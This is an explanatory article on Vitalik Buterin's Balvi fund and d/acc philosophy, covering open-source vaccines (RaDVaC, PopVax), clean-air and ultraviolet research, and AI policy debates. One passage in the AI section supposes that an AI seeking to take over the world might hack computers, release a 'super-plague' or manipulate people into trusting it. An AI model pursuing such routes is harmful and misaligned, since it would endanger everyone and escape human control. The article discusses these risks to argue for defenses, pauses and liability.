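# Vitalik Buterin's funding of biodefense and defensive technology

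## Where the money came from and why it goes to defense

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer and writer who co-founded Ethereum, a public blockchain on which people hold digital tokens and run programs that no single company controls. Since 2021 he has given away a large amount of cryptocurrency, much of it to protect against pandemics.

Buterin has funded most of the biological work through the Balvi Filantropic Fund (Balvi), which he co-founded in January 2022 and directs. He now describes this work as part of d/acc, his wider program to speed up technologies that make people safer without concentrating power. Balvi's first grants were a response to COVID-19 and came before d/acc, which he set out in November 2023.

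### What d/acc means

The name plays on "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to progress as fast as possible. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) shared much of that enthusiasm. He wrote that even a decade of delay is very harmful, and criticized the slow approval of COVID tests and malaria vaccines. But he argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the profit motive alone will not lead it in the right direction. As an example, he pointed to the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed to act.

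He let the "d" stand for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. The last comes from differential technology development, an older idea among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The idea is to advance protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

The program is based on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to protect against a harm compared with how hard it is to cause it. Buterin argues that open, loosely governed societies can survive without a strong protector where defense is easy. His main example is Switzerland, with its mountains, powerful cantons and referendums, which he contrasts with the Eurasian steppe, where defense is hard. A few historical cases can't establish a general rule, and he grants that Swiss political skill also played a part. His modern examples show the mechanism more clearly. If computers are secure,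 governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and if vaccines arrive quickly, they have less reason to go after people who spread a disease.

Buterin also had a practical reason for preferring protection to punishment. While advising Gitcoin Grants, a program that funds Ethereum-related projects, he proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's funding as well as to raise it. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central authority find it very hard to agree on penalties for harm, which they don't have to do if a tool blocks the harm.

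Buterin sorts defensive technology into four fields: physical infrastructure, biology, cyber defense and what he calls info defense. He separates the last two by whether people readily agree on who the attacker is, as they do when a digital wallet is stolen but not when a post is misleading. He admits that the boundaries of his sorting are not always clear. Nuclear weapons favor attack, for instance, but he counts nuclear power as neutral.

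In a follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explained why he wants technology to be decentralized, defensive and accelerating all at once. He considered what goes wrong when someone gives up one of the three.

People who drop the focus on defense end up with a decentralized version of e/acc. That may keep one feared group from ruling the world, but if attack stays easier than defense, the risk of catastrophe remains, and someone can eventually pose as the protector and hold power permanently. It also doesn't help humans as a whole if AI systems become more powerful than they are.

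Dropping decentralization means trusting a central authority with everyone's safety, and Buterin objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He gives three examples from the COVID-19 pandemic. He writes that research funded by major governments may have started it, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne, and that coercive distancing and vaccine mandates provoked a political backlash. The first example is uncertain, as he acknowledges, because the origin of the virus is still disputed, but the other two do not depend on it.

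Buterin argues that giving up acceleration would deprive people of benefits with each year of delay, and that the restraint would not last because whoever cheats most gets ahead. He acknowledges that slowing down has sometimes worked, as with nuclear non-proliferation so far, but thinks it cannot work forever.

### From Shiba Inu coins to Balvi

The money came from a publicity stunt in which the makers of Shiba Inu (SHIB) sent Buterin about half of all the coins without asking him. SHIB is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly because of a joke and in the hope that its price will rise. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, dates the transfer to 2020, while Haig's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics* dates it to early 2021. Both report that Buterin destroyed about 90% of his holding, meaning he sent the tokens to an address from which nobody can retrieve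 them.

In May 2021 he gave 50 trillion SHIB to CryptoRelief, a fund that Sandeep Nailwal, co-founder of the blockchain company Polygon, had started the month before to help India through its COVID crisis. CoinDesk (2022) valued the gift at about $1.2 billion on the day. A tally in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how effective altruists influenced vitalik buterin to donate*, has $1 billion. The same tally lists gifts in ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency:

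- 13,292 ETH to GiveWell, which recommends charities on their cost-effectiveness
- 1,050 ETH to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI
- 500 ETH to the Charter Cities Institute

Buterin also gave SHIB to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. News accounts of the windfall tend to omit this gift. They report that he destroyed nine-tenths of the coins and sent one-tenth to India, but those fractions can only be approximate because they leave nothing for the institute.

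The billion-dollar figures are face values, the market price of one coin multiplied by the number of coins. Nobody received any of these amounts, and selling trillions of a thinly traded coin drives its price down. Estimates of the destroyed coins' value also differ. At CoinDesk's price they would have been worth nearly $11 billion, while Haig gives "more than $6B".

The amount raised from the SHIB can be roughly estimated. In January 2022 CryptoRelief returned $100 million to Buterin in USDC, a digital token meant to hold the value of one US dollar. In June 2023 he and Nailwal announced a further $100 million, of which $90 million came from CryptoRelief's SHIB money and $10 million from Buterin himself. Nailwal said then that CryptoRelief still held more than $200 million for work in India. Added to the $100 million returned in 2022, that makes at least $300 million if the $90 million was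 still in the treasury when he gave that figure, and at least $390 million if it had already left. Money already spent in India would raise the total, and any gifts from other donors would lower the share that came from SHIB. These totals suggest that the coins brought in roughly a quarter to a third of their face value.

Indian law was part of the reason $100 million came back to Buterin. In tweets quoted by CoinDesk, Nailwal explained that the fund's money had come from abroad, that its mandate was to spend in India, and that as an Indian citizen he had to be extra cautious about what he backed. He said Buterin, "a non-Indian", could move faster and take bigger risks. Buterin did so through Balvi. The forum post *vitalik creates usd100m org to fund covid science and relief* reproduces his announcement, which promised "higher-risk higher-reward" science and relief projects worldwide, including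 vaccine research, air filtration and ventilation, and testing.

By late 2023 the funding had widened to include long COVID (symptoms that last months or years after infection), germ-killing ultraviolet light, masks and early detection of outbreaks. Buterin compares this work to that of the 19th-century engineers who beat cholera by cleaning the water supply. He expects more pandemics because cities are growing denser, people fly more, factory farms breed new strains of influenza, and a customer can design a genetic sequence and have a laboratory ship it within five days. He worries especially about an engineered plague, because nobody may be able to tell who released it. He hopes for a world that could go from the start of an outbreak to a locally made vaccine within a month, without needing mandates.

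Buterin wrote in 2023 that Balvi "has insisted that projects it funds must be open source", meaning that grantees must publish their designs and methods for others to check and copy. The terms of that June's $100 million, which Unchained quotes as "maximal viable open-source", were softer because they would let a grantee argue that some part cannot be published.

Buterin has said that he makes the decisions himself. He wrote in the announcement that he would "personally deploy these funds with the help of science advisors", but he did not name the advisers there or describe how he would choose among proposals. Both of his essays thank "Balvi volunteers" for comments, so other people do work around the fund. He published the fund's blockchain address, where anyone can see how much money moved and when, but not why one proposal was chosen over another. For the 2023 money he used a multi-signature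 wallet, which pays out only when enough keyholders approve. This guards against theft and against one person acting alone, but it doesn't let outsiders see how the keyholders judge the science.

This fits a little awkwardly with his philosophy. In 2023 he complained about plans to save the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". A grant fund has much less power than the AI company boards he had in mind, and one person can back a strange idea faster than a committee can. Still, Balvi funds work that spreads power without spreading power over its own funding decisions. In his gift to the Future of Life Institute, by contrast, Buterin handed the coins to an existing organization with its own leaders and gave up most of his say over how the coins were used.

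### Why he gives the money away

Defensive technology is often hard to fund through investment because, as Buterin writes in the 2025 essay, many projects are public goods, which benefit very many people but have no natural way to charge them. Everyone in a building breathes the cleaner air, whoever paid for the filter. Decentralization makes the problem worse, since businesses often earn money by controlling something, such as a patent, a platform or a secret process, and d/acc aims to remove points of control. Some Balvi grantees build successful companies on open designs, he notes, but others need continuing support.

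Buterin takes two complaints about public-goods funding seriously. Governments have used it to justify heavy-handed planning, and it tends to reward projects that sound good and people with connections. His answer is to design neutral rules for distributing money, a long-standing interest that has also shaped later grants. Balvi relies on personal choices instead of such rules, and the second complaint applies to it as much as to any other fund.

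Buterin's other reason is public trust. The leading vaccines are proprietary, as are the leading products in most d/acc fields, and he thinks secrecy has made the public trust them less. He even calls the biotech industry's resistance to scrutiny a mild form of centralized control. His claim about trust is plausible, but he does not estimate how much trust openness would restore. Few people who distrust a vaccine could check its production protocol themselves. The rest would have to trust someone else who had, so publishing it would at most give them a wider choice of whom to trust.

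### AI and the question of time

Concern about AI was part of d/acc from the beginning. In 2023 Buterin described AI as a new type of mind that might overtake humans, and he cited a survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5–10% on average. He also feared that a tiny elite of AI owners could use automated surveillance to control a whole country. He added that d/acc would make sense even if fears about AI proved largely unfounded.

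In his January 2025 essay, Buterin links defensive technology to AI safety. He suggests that an AI trying to take over the world might hack computers, release a "super-plague", or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. Cyber defense counters the hacking, biodefense the plague, and info defense the persuasion. By this reasoning, air filters also contribute to AI safety. These defenses are useful whether the threat comes from an AI, a government or an accident. But the list may be incomplete, and a defense built against natural viruses may fail against one designed to evade it.

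Critics from the AI safety community raised a different objection, which Buterin called the most compelling he had heard. They said the world could focus on building these good things if it had 50 years to prepare, but human-level AI may be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that the dangerous work therefore also has to be slowed down, through regulation that will upset powerful people. Buterin conceded that his first essay had offered little more than vague appeals on how to do this. He then asked what rules he would support if the risk were high and perhaps five years remained.

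Buterin was wary of AI rules that could soon become outdated. SB-1047, a California bill, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterward the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also expected governments to exempt their own militaries from such rules, and he considered militaries the most likely source of a disaster.

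Buterin's preferred tool is liability, which would let people sue whoever causes harm through AI. He would start with users, because they decide what a system does and pressure on them favors AI that works as a tool over AI that acts autonomously. Some users could not be identified or could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that develop models or offer them as a service. He also suggests holding owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks to cause harm. A laboratory that might have to pay for a plague made on its machines would have a strong reason to secure them. This kind of liability would give defensive technology the paying customers that public goods lack.

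If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would turn to hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, a "soft pause". In his preferred version, industrial AI machines would carry a chip that lets them run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all sign an approval each week. Each signature would apply to every device, so the bodies could not stop one country's machines while keeping another's running. Consumer computers would be exempt.

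Buterin calls both measures imperfect stopgaps. He expects a laptop to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, and the pause is meant to give people time to develop defenses. But the chip would govern only machines built with it, so governments would have to require it years before the emergency. The three bodies would also have to exist by then and be trusted by rivals. If the critics are right about the timeline, there wouldn't be enough time to do this. The reply is stronger if AI develops over a decade or more, but d/acc also needs it least in that case.

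### The answer to Scott Alexander

The question came back in the autumn of 2026, after AI had gone, in Buterin's summary, from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis in two years. Scott Alexander, an essayist Buterin has admired since his teens, had criticized a strategy called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), which asks employees who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world to quit and warn the public. Alexander wanted to keep open what he calls Plan C. Under this plan, as Buterin (2026) summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, companies that care about safety race ahead of those that do not, pause together at the brink of dangerous superintelligence, use their lead to make one AI safe, and release it just before the others catch up. Alexander still supports advocacy for a pause for everyone, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott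 Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, while disagreeing with him about SURA.

Buterin's essay, dated 28 November 2026, rejects Plan C, though he claims only "medium confidence" in all of it. He argues that in practice the plan amounts to openly nationalist calls to race, which say that we are the good guys and so must get there first. Against it, he cites one of Alexander's older ideas, that decent people should prefer weapons that work better for the good side than for the bad, such as logical argument rather than violence. D/acc rests on the same preference, for tools that protect better than they destroy.

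Buterin had already told 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, why a lead in AI worries him so much. If every AI grows exponentially, he said, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the leader's advantage widens, and a sudden breakthrough could let whoever finds it take everything. Supporters of Plan C can accept that reasoning and conclude that the leader should be someone careful, but Buterin doubts that outsiders can know who will stay careful. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he also warned that several companies following the plan at once would see one another as threats and start an arms race.

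His position is mostly the one he held in January 2025, when he opposed a proposal that the United States race to a decisive lead and then dictate limits to China. He wrote then that if people must accept limits, everyone should accept them on an equal footing. He now argues against the AI companies that put safety first, and he is warmer in his defense of "open-weights" developers in China and elsewhere, who publish their models for anyone to download and run. EconoTimes describes his alternative as public access to models combined with distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. That short list omits liability and the hardware pause, but the omission is weak evidence that he has dropped either.

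Open weights are a hard case for Buterin's own test of whether a technology favors defense. He argues that they broaden access to defensive tools and reduce the advantage of closed laboratories, and both claims seem right. But attackers can use them too, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Whether publishing weights favors defense therefore depends on how quickly defenders can use the same models, in hospitals and water plants as much as in software companies.

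## Open-source vaccines: RaDVaC and PopVax

Balvi's first round of grants, in May 2022, included a reported $2.5 million for the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative (RaDVaC), a nonprofit that publishes instructions for making experimental vaccines. Balvi also paid for work at PopVax, an Indian company that first gave its COVID-19 vaccine to people on 31 August 2026. Both groups use the term "open-source", but RaDVaC published its recipe before anyone had run a trial, and PopVax plans to publish after its first trial ends.

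### RaDVaC's nasal vaccine

In March 2020 Preston Estep, a geneticist, emailed associates to ask whether anyone was developing an open-source COVID vaccine. He found no such project, started one with several colleagues, and took the first dose himself on 30 March.

The vaccine is a liquid taken through the nose. Its active ingredients are peptides, short pieces of protein that match parts of the coronavirus but cannot cause an infection. Chitosan, a material usually made from shellfish, gathers the peptides into tiny particles. Some peptides should prompt the body to make antibodies, which stick to the virus, and others should train T cells, which kill infected cells. RaDVaC wanted this response in the lining of the airways, where the virus usually enters.

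Laboratories can order peptides from commercial suppliers, so updating the vaccine mostly means ordering different ones. By January 2022 RaDVaC had published twelve versions, the last with a fragment matching the Omicron variant.

The frequent changes also made the vaccine hard to test. RaDVaC's *SARS-CoV-2 Peptide Vaccine, Gen 10* (2021) explained that clinical trials require a fixed design and that ethics committees could not approve a protocol that kept changing. No committee or drug regulator had reviewed the vaccine, and nobody had run an organized trial. The group did not promise protection and said that even a measurable immune response would not guarantee it. It also warned of allergic reactions, unforeseen long-term effects and a possibly higher risk of infection if someone used the vaccine wrongly.

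The human evidence on RaDVaC's vaccines comes from self-experiments. RaDVaC said that hundreds of people had taken them by early 2021. Scott Alexander put the number at about fifty when his grants program gave RaDVaC $100,000 that December. There was no placebo group, so the volunteers' health cannot show whether the vaccine prevented infections. One RaDVaC member has agreed in an online discussion that the group should invest more in producing its own data.

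RaDVaC announced that the Balvi grant would "advance work to close the vaccine access gap". RaDVaC's original aim, quoted in Scientific American's *Do-It-Yourself Vaccines for COVID-19*, was to reduce harm at least until an effective commercial vaccine was widely available. Rich countries had several by May 2022, so the grant makes more sense as a bet on a cheap, adaptable method than on the nasal COVID vaccine itself. A month earlier, RaDVaC had also proposed testing for broad protection by exposing volunteers to several related viruses that differ in how much illness they cause. The proposal did not provide evidence of protection.

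### The dispute over self-administered vaccines

One of RaDVaC's leading scientists had claimed that "the FDA can't stop you" from making and taking your own vaccine. Writing in *Science*, Guerrini, Sherkow and colleagues (2020) replied that this is only partly true. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no authority over someone who makes a vaccine entirely from materials around the house, or who only publishes instructions. It does regulate vaccines and their ingredients when they cross state lines, even if nobody pays for them. RaDVaC had reportedly delivered materials to 70 people, and Guerrini and colleagues argued that supplying materials for homemade vaccines falls within the agency's authority. By April 2021 RaDVaC's terms ruled out supplying materials, equipment or finished doses, so its work was less likely to fall under that authority.

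Guerrini and colleagues' larger worry was that a homemade vaccine can hurt people who never take it. Users who wrongly believe they are immune may take more risks and infect others. They may also refuse to join trials of conventional vaccines, or be ineligible for them. If the FDA allowed such vaccines, the public might trust all vaccines less. Guerrini and colleagues considered citizen science valuable and wanted the agency to offer advice as well as enforce the rules, not to shut such work down. They also urged groups like RaDVaC to seek independent ethics review.

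A critic quoted by Motherboard called it irresponsible to post the instructions at all. RaDVaC's Alexander Hoekstra answered that he expected some individuals to make the vaccine, but that the purpose was to help researchers develop vaccines.

RaDVaC gave a fuller reply in its newsletter article *The Bioethics of DIY Vaccine Projects*, which mostly addresses a second critique in *Science*. The article argues that people distrust vaccines because of financial conflicts of interest and secrecy, and that RaDVaC avoids both by sharing its whole design and tentative results. It adds that trying a treatment on oneself before giving it to others is a centuries-old ethical standard, and that nothing showed the group opposed a conventional trial later.

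This is a fair answer to the charge of being reckless with other people's bodies, but a weaker answer to the concern about false reassurance. Someone who reads the recipe can learn what is in the vaccine, but not whether it works, which they need to know before walking into a crowd.

### PopVax and PVX-001

Soham Sankaran, a computer scientist with little training in biology, founded PopVax in late 2021. His first outside support was a $100,000 grant for early data on mRNA vaccines that can be stored at 2–8°C, according to the Gates Foundation's *PopVax Private Limited* (2021). Such vaccines would suit poorer countries, which have few ultracold freezers.

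Sankaran also persuaded Buterin and the Balvi team to back him. On its website, PopVax credits Balvi and the Gates Foundation with $20 million for the COVID vaccine but doesn't say how much each gave. The company has announced two agreements with the foundation: the first grant and one from October 2023 for $1.15 million to work on heat-stable delivery. If the foundation's other contributions were of similar size, Balvi paid most of the $20 million, but that is a guess.

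An mRNA vaccine gives the body instructions for making a piece of a virus instead of the piece itself. Messenger RNA (mRNA) is the molecule that carries the instructions for a protein from a cell's genes to the machinery that builds proteins. Manufacturers make mRNA with the instructions for a viral protein and enclose it in lipid nanoparticles, tiny fatty particles that protect it and help it enter cells. After the injection, cells make the protein until the mRNA breaks down. The immune system learns to recognize the protein and can respond faster to a later infection.

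The first approved mRNA vaccines against COVID cause cells to make the coronavirus's spike protein. PVX-001, PopVax's candidate vaccine, causes them to make a designed protein whose copies join up inside the cell into a ball, called a virus-like particle. Its surface displays many copies of the receptor-binding domain, the part of the spike that attaches to human cells. Immune cells that make antibodies react more strongly when they encounter many copies close together, and the antibodies often work against a wider range of variants.

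The HPV vaccine Gardasil and the malaria vaccine R21 also use virus-like particles, but their makers have to assemble and purify the particles outside the body. Sankaran (2026) writes in *PopVax Goes Clinical* that one version of Gardasil can take four years to manufacture. PopVax makes only the mRNA and its fatty shell, which takes a week, and the patient's cells assemble the particles. The company also designed one of the lipids in the shell and says the product can be stored in a refrigerator.

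PopVax used AI to design proteins. Sankaran traces the company's origin to reading about AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. PopVax says its machine-learning models generate protein designs, which it tests in the laboratory, and it uses the results to improve the models. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* calls PVX-001 "AI-designed", which slightly overstates AI's role because the protein is one of several components in the vaccine.

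The main results so far come from mice. PopVax measured neutralizing antibodies, which stop the virus from infecting cells, after vaccinating mice with a version of its design based on the original strain:

- Antibody levels were more than 50 times those from the same dose of mRNA for the same viral piece without the particle.
- They were more than 20 times those from the same dose of the mRNA sequence in a first-generation vaccine approved by the FDA.
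- The antibodies strongly neutralized the Gamma, Lambda and Omicron BA.1 variants, while those from the approved vaccine's sequence did not.

In an earlier announcement, PopVax had put the advantage over approved vaccines' sequences at 10 to 100 times for key variants.

The first comparison is the most informative about the design, because only the particle differed. It doesn't show how much AI contributed, since nobody compared the protein with one designed by older methods. The comparison with the approved vaccine used that vaccine's mRNA sequence, not the marketed product with its own lipids. BA.1 dates from the winter of 2021–22, and the virus has changed a great deal since. Large differences in mice are a good reason to run a human trial, but they do not predict how many infections the vaccine would prevent.

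PopVax first expected to hold that trial in the United States. It had announced that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases would run and sponsor it from early 2025. The incoming administration apparently cancelled it, according to *More Trials, More Results—and an Open Source mRNA Vax* (Bastian, 2026), a monthly survey of new COVID vaccines. PopVax then registered a Phase I trial in Australia and plans to enroll 36 healthy adults in Melbourne. Sankaran reports that 14 of them had received a dose by 6 October 2026, with no serious adverse events.

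A Phase I trial mainly checks safety. This one will also provide early data on the volunteers' antibodies, but it is far too small to measure protection against COVID.

### What "open" covers

| | RaDVaC's nasal vaccine | PopVax's PVX-001 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence and design | Published | Promised after Phase I |
| Production method | Published | Promised after Phase I |
| Data | Tentative results from self-experiments | Summary of mouse results; human trial under way |
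| Patent rights | Open license; anyone may use and adapt the work if they credit RaDVaC | Promise not to enforce PopVax's rights on vaccines against betacoronaviruses |

Nobody can yet test PopVax's promise, which applies only to betacoronaviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind COVID, SARS and MERS. A factory could therefore use PopVax's lipid and particle design in a COVID vaccine without paying, but might need a license to use them against tuberculosis. The pledge that Bastian quotes covers "design and manufacturing information" and does not mention trial data. PopVax also cannot waive patents that other companies hold on mRNA technology.

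The limits leave PopVax something to sell. It has raised more than $7.5 million from investors and hopes to earn revenue from licensed products in the United States. This arrangement is close to the "maximal viable" openness described in the terms of Balvi's 2023 funding, and it is probably easier to sustain than giving everything away.

Another manufacturer with the full recipe for PVX-001 would still need equipment for making RNA and nanoparticles, a supply of the special lipid, sterile filling lines and staff who know the process. It would have to show that every batch is pure and has the right dose, and its national regulator would have to approve the plant and the product. PopVax spent about four and a half years building its own technology and now employs more than 100 people. RaDVaC's vaccine needs simpler equipment, but a manufacturer would have to settle on one version and take it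 through trials from the beginning.

### Whether secrecy is the bottleneck

When PopVax finished its clinical batch in March 2026, Buterin presented it as an example of d/acc, although Sankaran had first approached him long before the term existed. According to Live Bitcoin News, Buterin argued that open-source vaccines let the whole world take part in manufacturing them and in understanding their medical properties. Sankaran also connects openness to public trust. In the abstract for a 2024 Devcon talk, *Verifiable Open Source Vaccines to Save Millions of Lives*, he warned that hesitancy may keep many people from benefiting from new vaccines, and he offered "radically greater transparency" as part of the answer.

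But a published recipe may not help much if the hard parts are trials and manufacturing. The best test so far is Corbevax, a COVID vaccine from a team led by Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi in Texas. In Devex's *How a Texas team created the first open source COVID-19 shot*, Hotez said the team had published "every aspect" of it. The team also transferred the technology, without patents, to manufacturers in India, Indonesia, Bangladesh and South Africa. Biological E, the Indian manufacturer, produced 250 million doses, a developer told The Nation's Health. The vaccine had emergency authorization in India by February 2022, but in the other three countries it was still waiting for clinical trials and regulators, according to Boston University's *Open Source COVID-19 Vaccine Offers Potential Pathway for Vaccinating the World* (2022).

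All four had the same free recipe, so secrecy cannot explain the difference. Biological E had a head start in production and already had regulatory approval. PopVax's history supports the same conclusion. It was held up by the lack of a trial for about a year and a half, from the planned start of its American trial to the first dose in Melbourne.

But Corbevax is also good evidence for openness. As Boston University notes, its developers managed without the large American and European drug companies or any change to global patent rules. Besides publishing the recipe, they worked directly with the manufacturers. They were less open with data, because Biological E decides how to publish its own trial results. People who distrust the vaccine may therefore be able to read the recipe but still have to wait for the evidence.

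Open-source vaccines would help most where factories already have the equipment and approvals to make them. PopVax says its production process changes little from one mRNA sequence to the next, so a plant already using it could switch to a vaccine for a new variant fairly quickly. The fast local manufacture that Buterin wants in the next pandemic would require someone to pay for those plants and keep them running in the years before it.

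The other objection is that people can misuse open biological knowledge. A vaccine recipe like this poses little risk because it describes only a fragment of a virus, and the fragment cannot spread. General tools for designing biological molecules are more worrying because they have many uses. PopVax warns that advanced AI models might enable people with no scientific background to make new pathogens. It proposes to counter this threat by designing vaccines quickly and manufacturing them in many places.

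That answer depends on speed, and defenders must test a vaccine, produce it and get it to people, while an attacker can skip all of that. But a developer can be open about a vaccine without publishing everything behind it. A factory needs the sequence, the production steps and the quality tests, but not the software that designed the protein.

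## Clean air, outbreak detection and long COVID

Scientists can't design a vaccine until they have identified the virus, but an air filter or germ-killing lamp that is already running works against a virus nobody has seen before, even one engineered to escape existing vaccines. People in the room also don't have to follow the news, trust their government or remember a mask to benefit.

Buterin gave a ten-minute talk called *Visions of a Viable d/acc Biosafety Strategy* at Devcon in November 2024. In his January 2025 essay, he imagined a pandemic in 2042. Most people do nothing at first and rely on the filters and ventilation around them. About 60% put on a mask when an air tester detects the virus and stay home if they test positive. That is enough to bring the average number of people each patient infects below one, because heavy air filtering has already greatly reduced it. The outbreak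 disappears within two months.

The disease in the story spreads through the air. Buterin considers airborne spread the most important route to guard against, but air filters would do nothing about a virus carried by mosquitoes or contaminated water.

### How clean air lowers the risk

Engineers estimate the risk of catching a disease from shared air with the Wells-Riley equation:

P = 1 − exp(−Iqpt/Q)

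P is the chance that a person without immunity becomes infected. The other terms are:

- I: the number of infectious people in the room
- q: the number of infectious doses that each of them breathes out per hour
- p: the volume of air that a person breathes, in cubic meters per hour
- t: the time spent in the room, in hours
- Q: the supply of clean air, in cubic meters per hour

Infectious people add Iq doses to the air each hour, and the clean air dilutes them to Iq/Q doses per cubic meter. Someone who breathes in pt cubic meters therefore inhales Iqpt/Q doses on average. The doses arrive at random, and the exponential term is the chance of inhaling none. If people inhale one dose each on average, about 37% inhale none and the other 63% become infected.

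Suppose one infected person breathes out 25 doses an hour, and someone else spends two hours in the same room, breathing half a cubic meter of air an hour. The second person's risk of infection is about 22% if the room gets 100 cubic meters of clean air an hour, and about 4% if it gets 600.

These figures assume the air is well mixed, so everyone breathes the same concentration of virus. In a real room, a person sitting next to the patient breathes in more virus than someone by the far wall, and a ceiling lamp or a filter in the corner may not clean the air between two people in time. The result also depends heavily on the disease. If the patient breathed out 250 doses an hour, 600 cubic meters of clean air would still leave a risk of 34%, compared with 92% with 100 cubic meters.

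Engineers usually measure the supply of clean air in air changes per hour, where one air change equals the volume of the room. In a room of 75 cubic meters, the two cases above correspond to 1.3 and 8 air changes per hour. Complex Systems' *The economics of putting germicidal light in every room*, a podcast interview with two people from a lamp company, gives typical values of about 0.5 for a house, 1.5 for an office and 10–20 for hospitals and aircraft. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends at least 5.

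Reaching that target with outdoor air alone is expensive because all of that air has to be heated or cooled. Filters clean indoor air so it can be recirculated. Germicidal ultraviolet light (UVC) stops airborne germs from infecting people but doesn't remove them, so engineers express its effect as "equivalent" air changes.

### The grants for clean air

In March 2023 UC San Diego announced a $15 million gift to set up the Meta-Institute for Airborne Disease in a Changing Climate. Its co-directors were the atmospheric chemist Kim Prather and the computational chemist Rommie Amaro, according to CAICE, an aerosol research center at the university. The institute was to study how, when and where airborne germs spread, according to the University of Minnesota's *ME Professor Chris Hogan Part of $15M Donation*.

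The conditions on openness were unusually clear. Times of San Diego (2023) reports that the institute agreed to publish Balvi-funded research in open-access journals and put its data online. It also agreed to release into the public domain its rights in any research equipment it developed with the money, so that anyone could copy the designs without a license. PopVax promised less openness for its vaccine, but a company gives up more than a university does when it lets competitors copy its work.

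The University of Maryland received $9.4 million for research on germicidal ultraviolet light under Donald Milton, who studies how people pass respiratory viruses to one another. Milton says that such lamps can kill half the germs floating in a room every two minutes or less. That works out at about 21 equivalent air changes an hour, as good as a well-ventilated hospital. Maryland Today's *Record-breaking $9.4M Crypto Gift to Fund Study of Air Disinfection* lists five plans for the money:

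- add ultraviolet light to a randomized trial at a hotel, which tests whether respiratory viruses spread through the air
- study what the public thinks of the lamps and how to explain them
- train and certify technicians to install and maintain them
- find lamp layouts that work even when the germs come from someone sitting nearby, using viruses that infect only bacteria
- test the lamps' effect on transmission in a local restaurant chain

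The fourth plan deals directly with the equation's weak point, the assumption of well-mixed air.

Balvi also gave $300,000 to Arizona State University to raise awareness of indoor air quality and improve access to portable air cleaning, according to ASU News' *ASU receives 1st cryptocurrency gift to support clean air work* (2022). It gave the University of Connecticut the same amount for cleaner air in schools. The UConn Foundation's *UConn Indoor Air Quality Initiative, Funded Through Cryptocurrency, Works to Protect Schools* describes Balvi's purpose as quickly funding valuable COVID projects that traditional funders tend to overlook.

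The Maryland gift only partly fits that purpose. The National Institutes of Health had already committed $15 million to the larger study that includes the hotel trial, so the basic question was not neglected. Training technicians and studying public attitudes are better examples of neglected work. Even with good laboratory results, the lamps will not clean the air in restaurants if nobody can install them safely or customers are afraid to sit under them.

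Balvi also helped to fund a published study of a different use of ultraviolet light. *Performance of an Autonomous Sanitary Sterilisation Ultraviolet Machine (ASSUM) on terminal disinfection*, by Herrera, Roca and colleagues in Barcelona, examined a machine that disinfects operating theaters and care-unit rooms after use. Balvi shared the cost with a local company, Biancoblas. The study is relevant to hospital hygiene, but the machine works between patients, whereas people catch airborne diseases from one another while they are in a room together.

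### Whether fewer germs mean fewer infections

There are two main ways to use UVC around people. Conventional lamps emit light at about 254 nanometers, which can injure eyes and skin, so installers aim them across the upper part of a room and rely on air currents to carry germs up into the beam. Far-UVC lamps emit a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometers, which hardly penetrates living skin, so they can shine through the whole room, including the air between two people.

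Upper-room UV-C and far-UVC both clearly reduce the amount of live virus in the air. Memic, Cadnum and Donskey (2025), in *Efficacy of an upper room ultraviolet-C (UV-C) technology*, released a harmless test virus into a room with six air changes an hour. One upper-room system and two far-UVC systems were about equally effective at reducing it. *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* also reports a large reduction in an occupied room. *Exploring Far-UVC*, a summary of a long report by the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, cites a laboratory experiment in which far-UVC had the same effect as 184 air changes an hour. It describes real-world data on safety and effectiveness as still pending.

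The evidence that the lamps prevent infections is much weaker. William Wells, after whom the equation is partly named, and his wife Mildred put ultraviolet lamps in Philadelphia classrooms. The lamps protected the children from a measles epidemic in 1940, according to The New York Times' *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026), but the couple failed to persuade their colleagues.

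Recent trials have mostly taken place in care homes, where respiratory infections are common and often dangerous. The review *Environmental Disinfection in Long-Term Care Facilities* describes a well-designed Australian trial. Shoubridge and colleagues divided each of four homes into two 44-bed zones. They ran working ultraviolet units in one zone and inactive units in the other, then switched them. Zones with working units had 0.36 fewer respiratory infections on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.09 fewer to 0.37 more. The trial did not show a benefit, but it did not rule out a useful one either.

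The same review includes a larger study with a weaker design. Jutkowitz and colleagues compared 81 nursing homes before and after they installed ultraviolet units in their air conditioning. COVID cases fell by 1.69 per 1,000 residents per week, again not a statistically significant change, and deaths did not change. Before-and-after comparisons are especially hard to interpret for COVID because infections rise and fall in waves for many other reasons. Urrutia and colleagues did find a benefit from an air-conditioning system with ultraviolet light, but the system also contained material for removing chemical vapors, so the study did not test the light alone.

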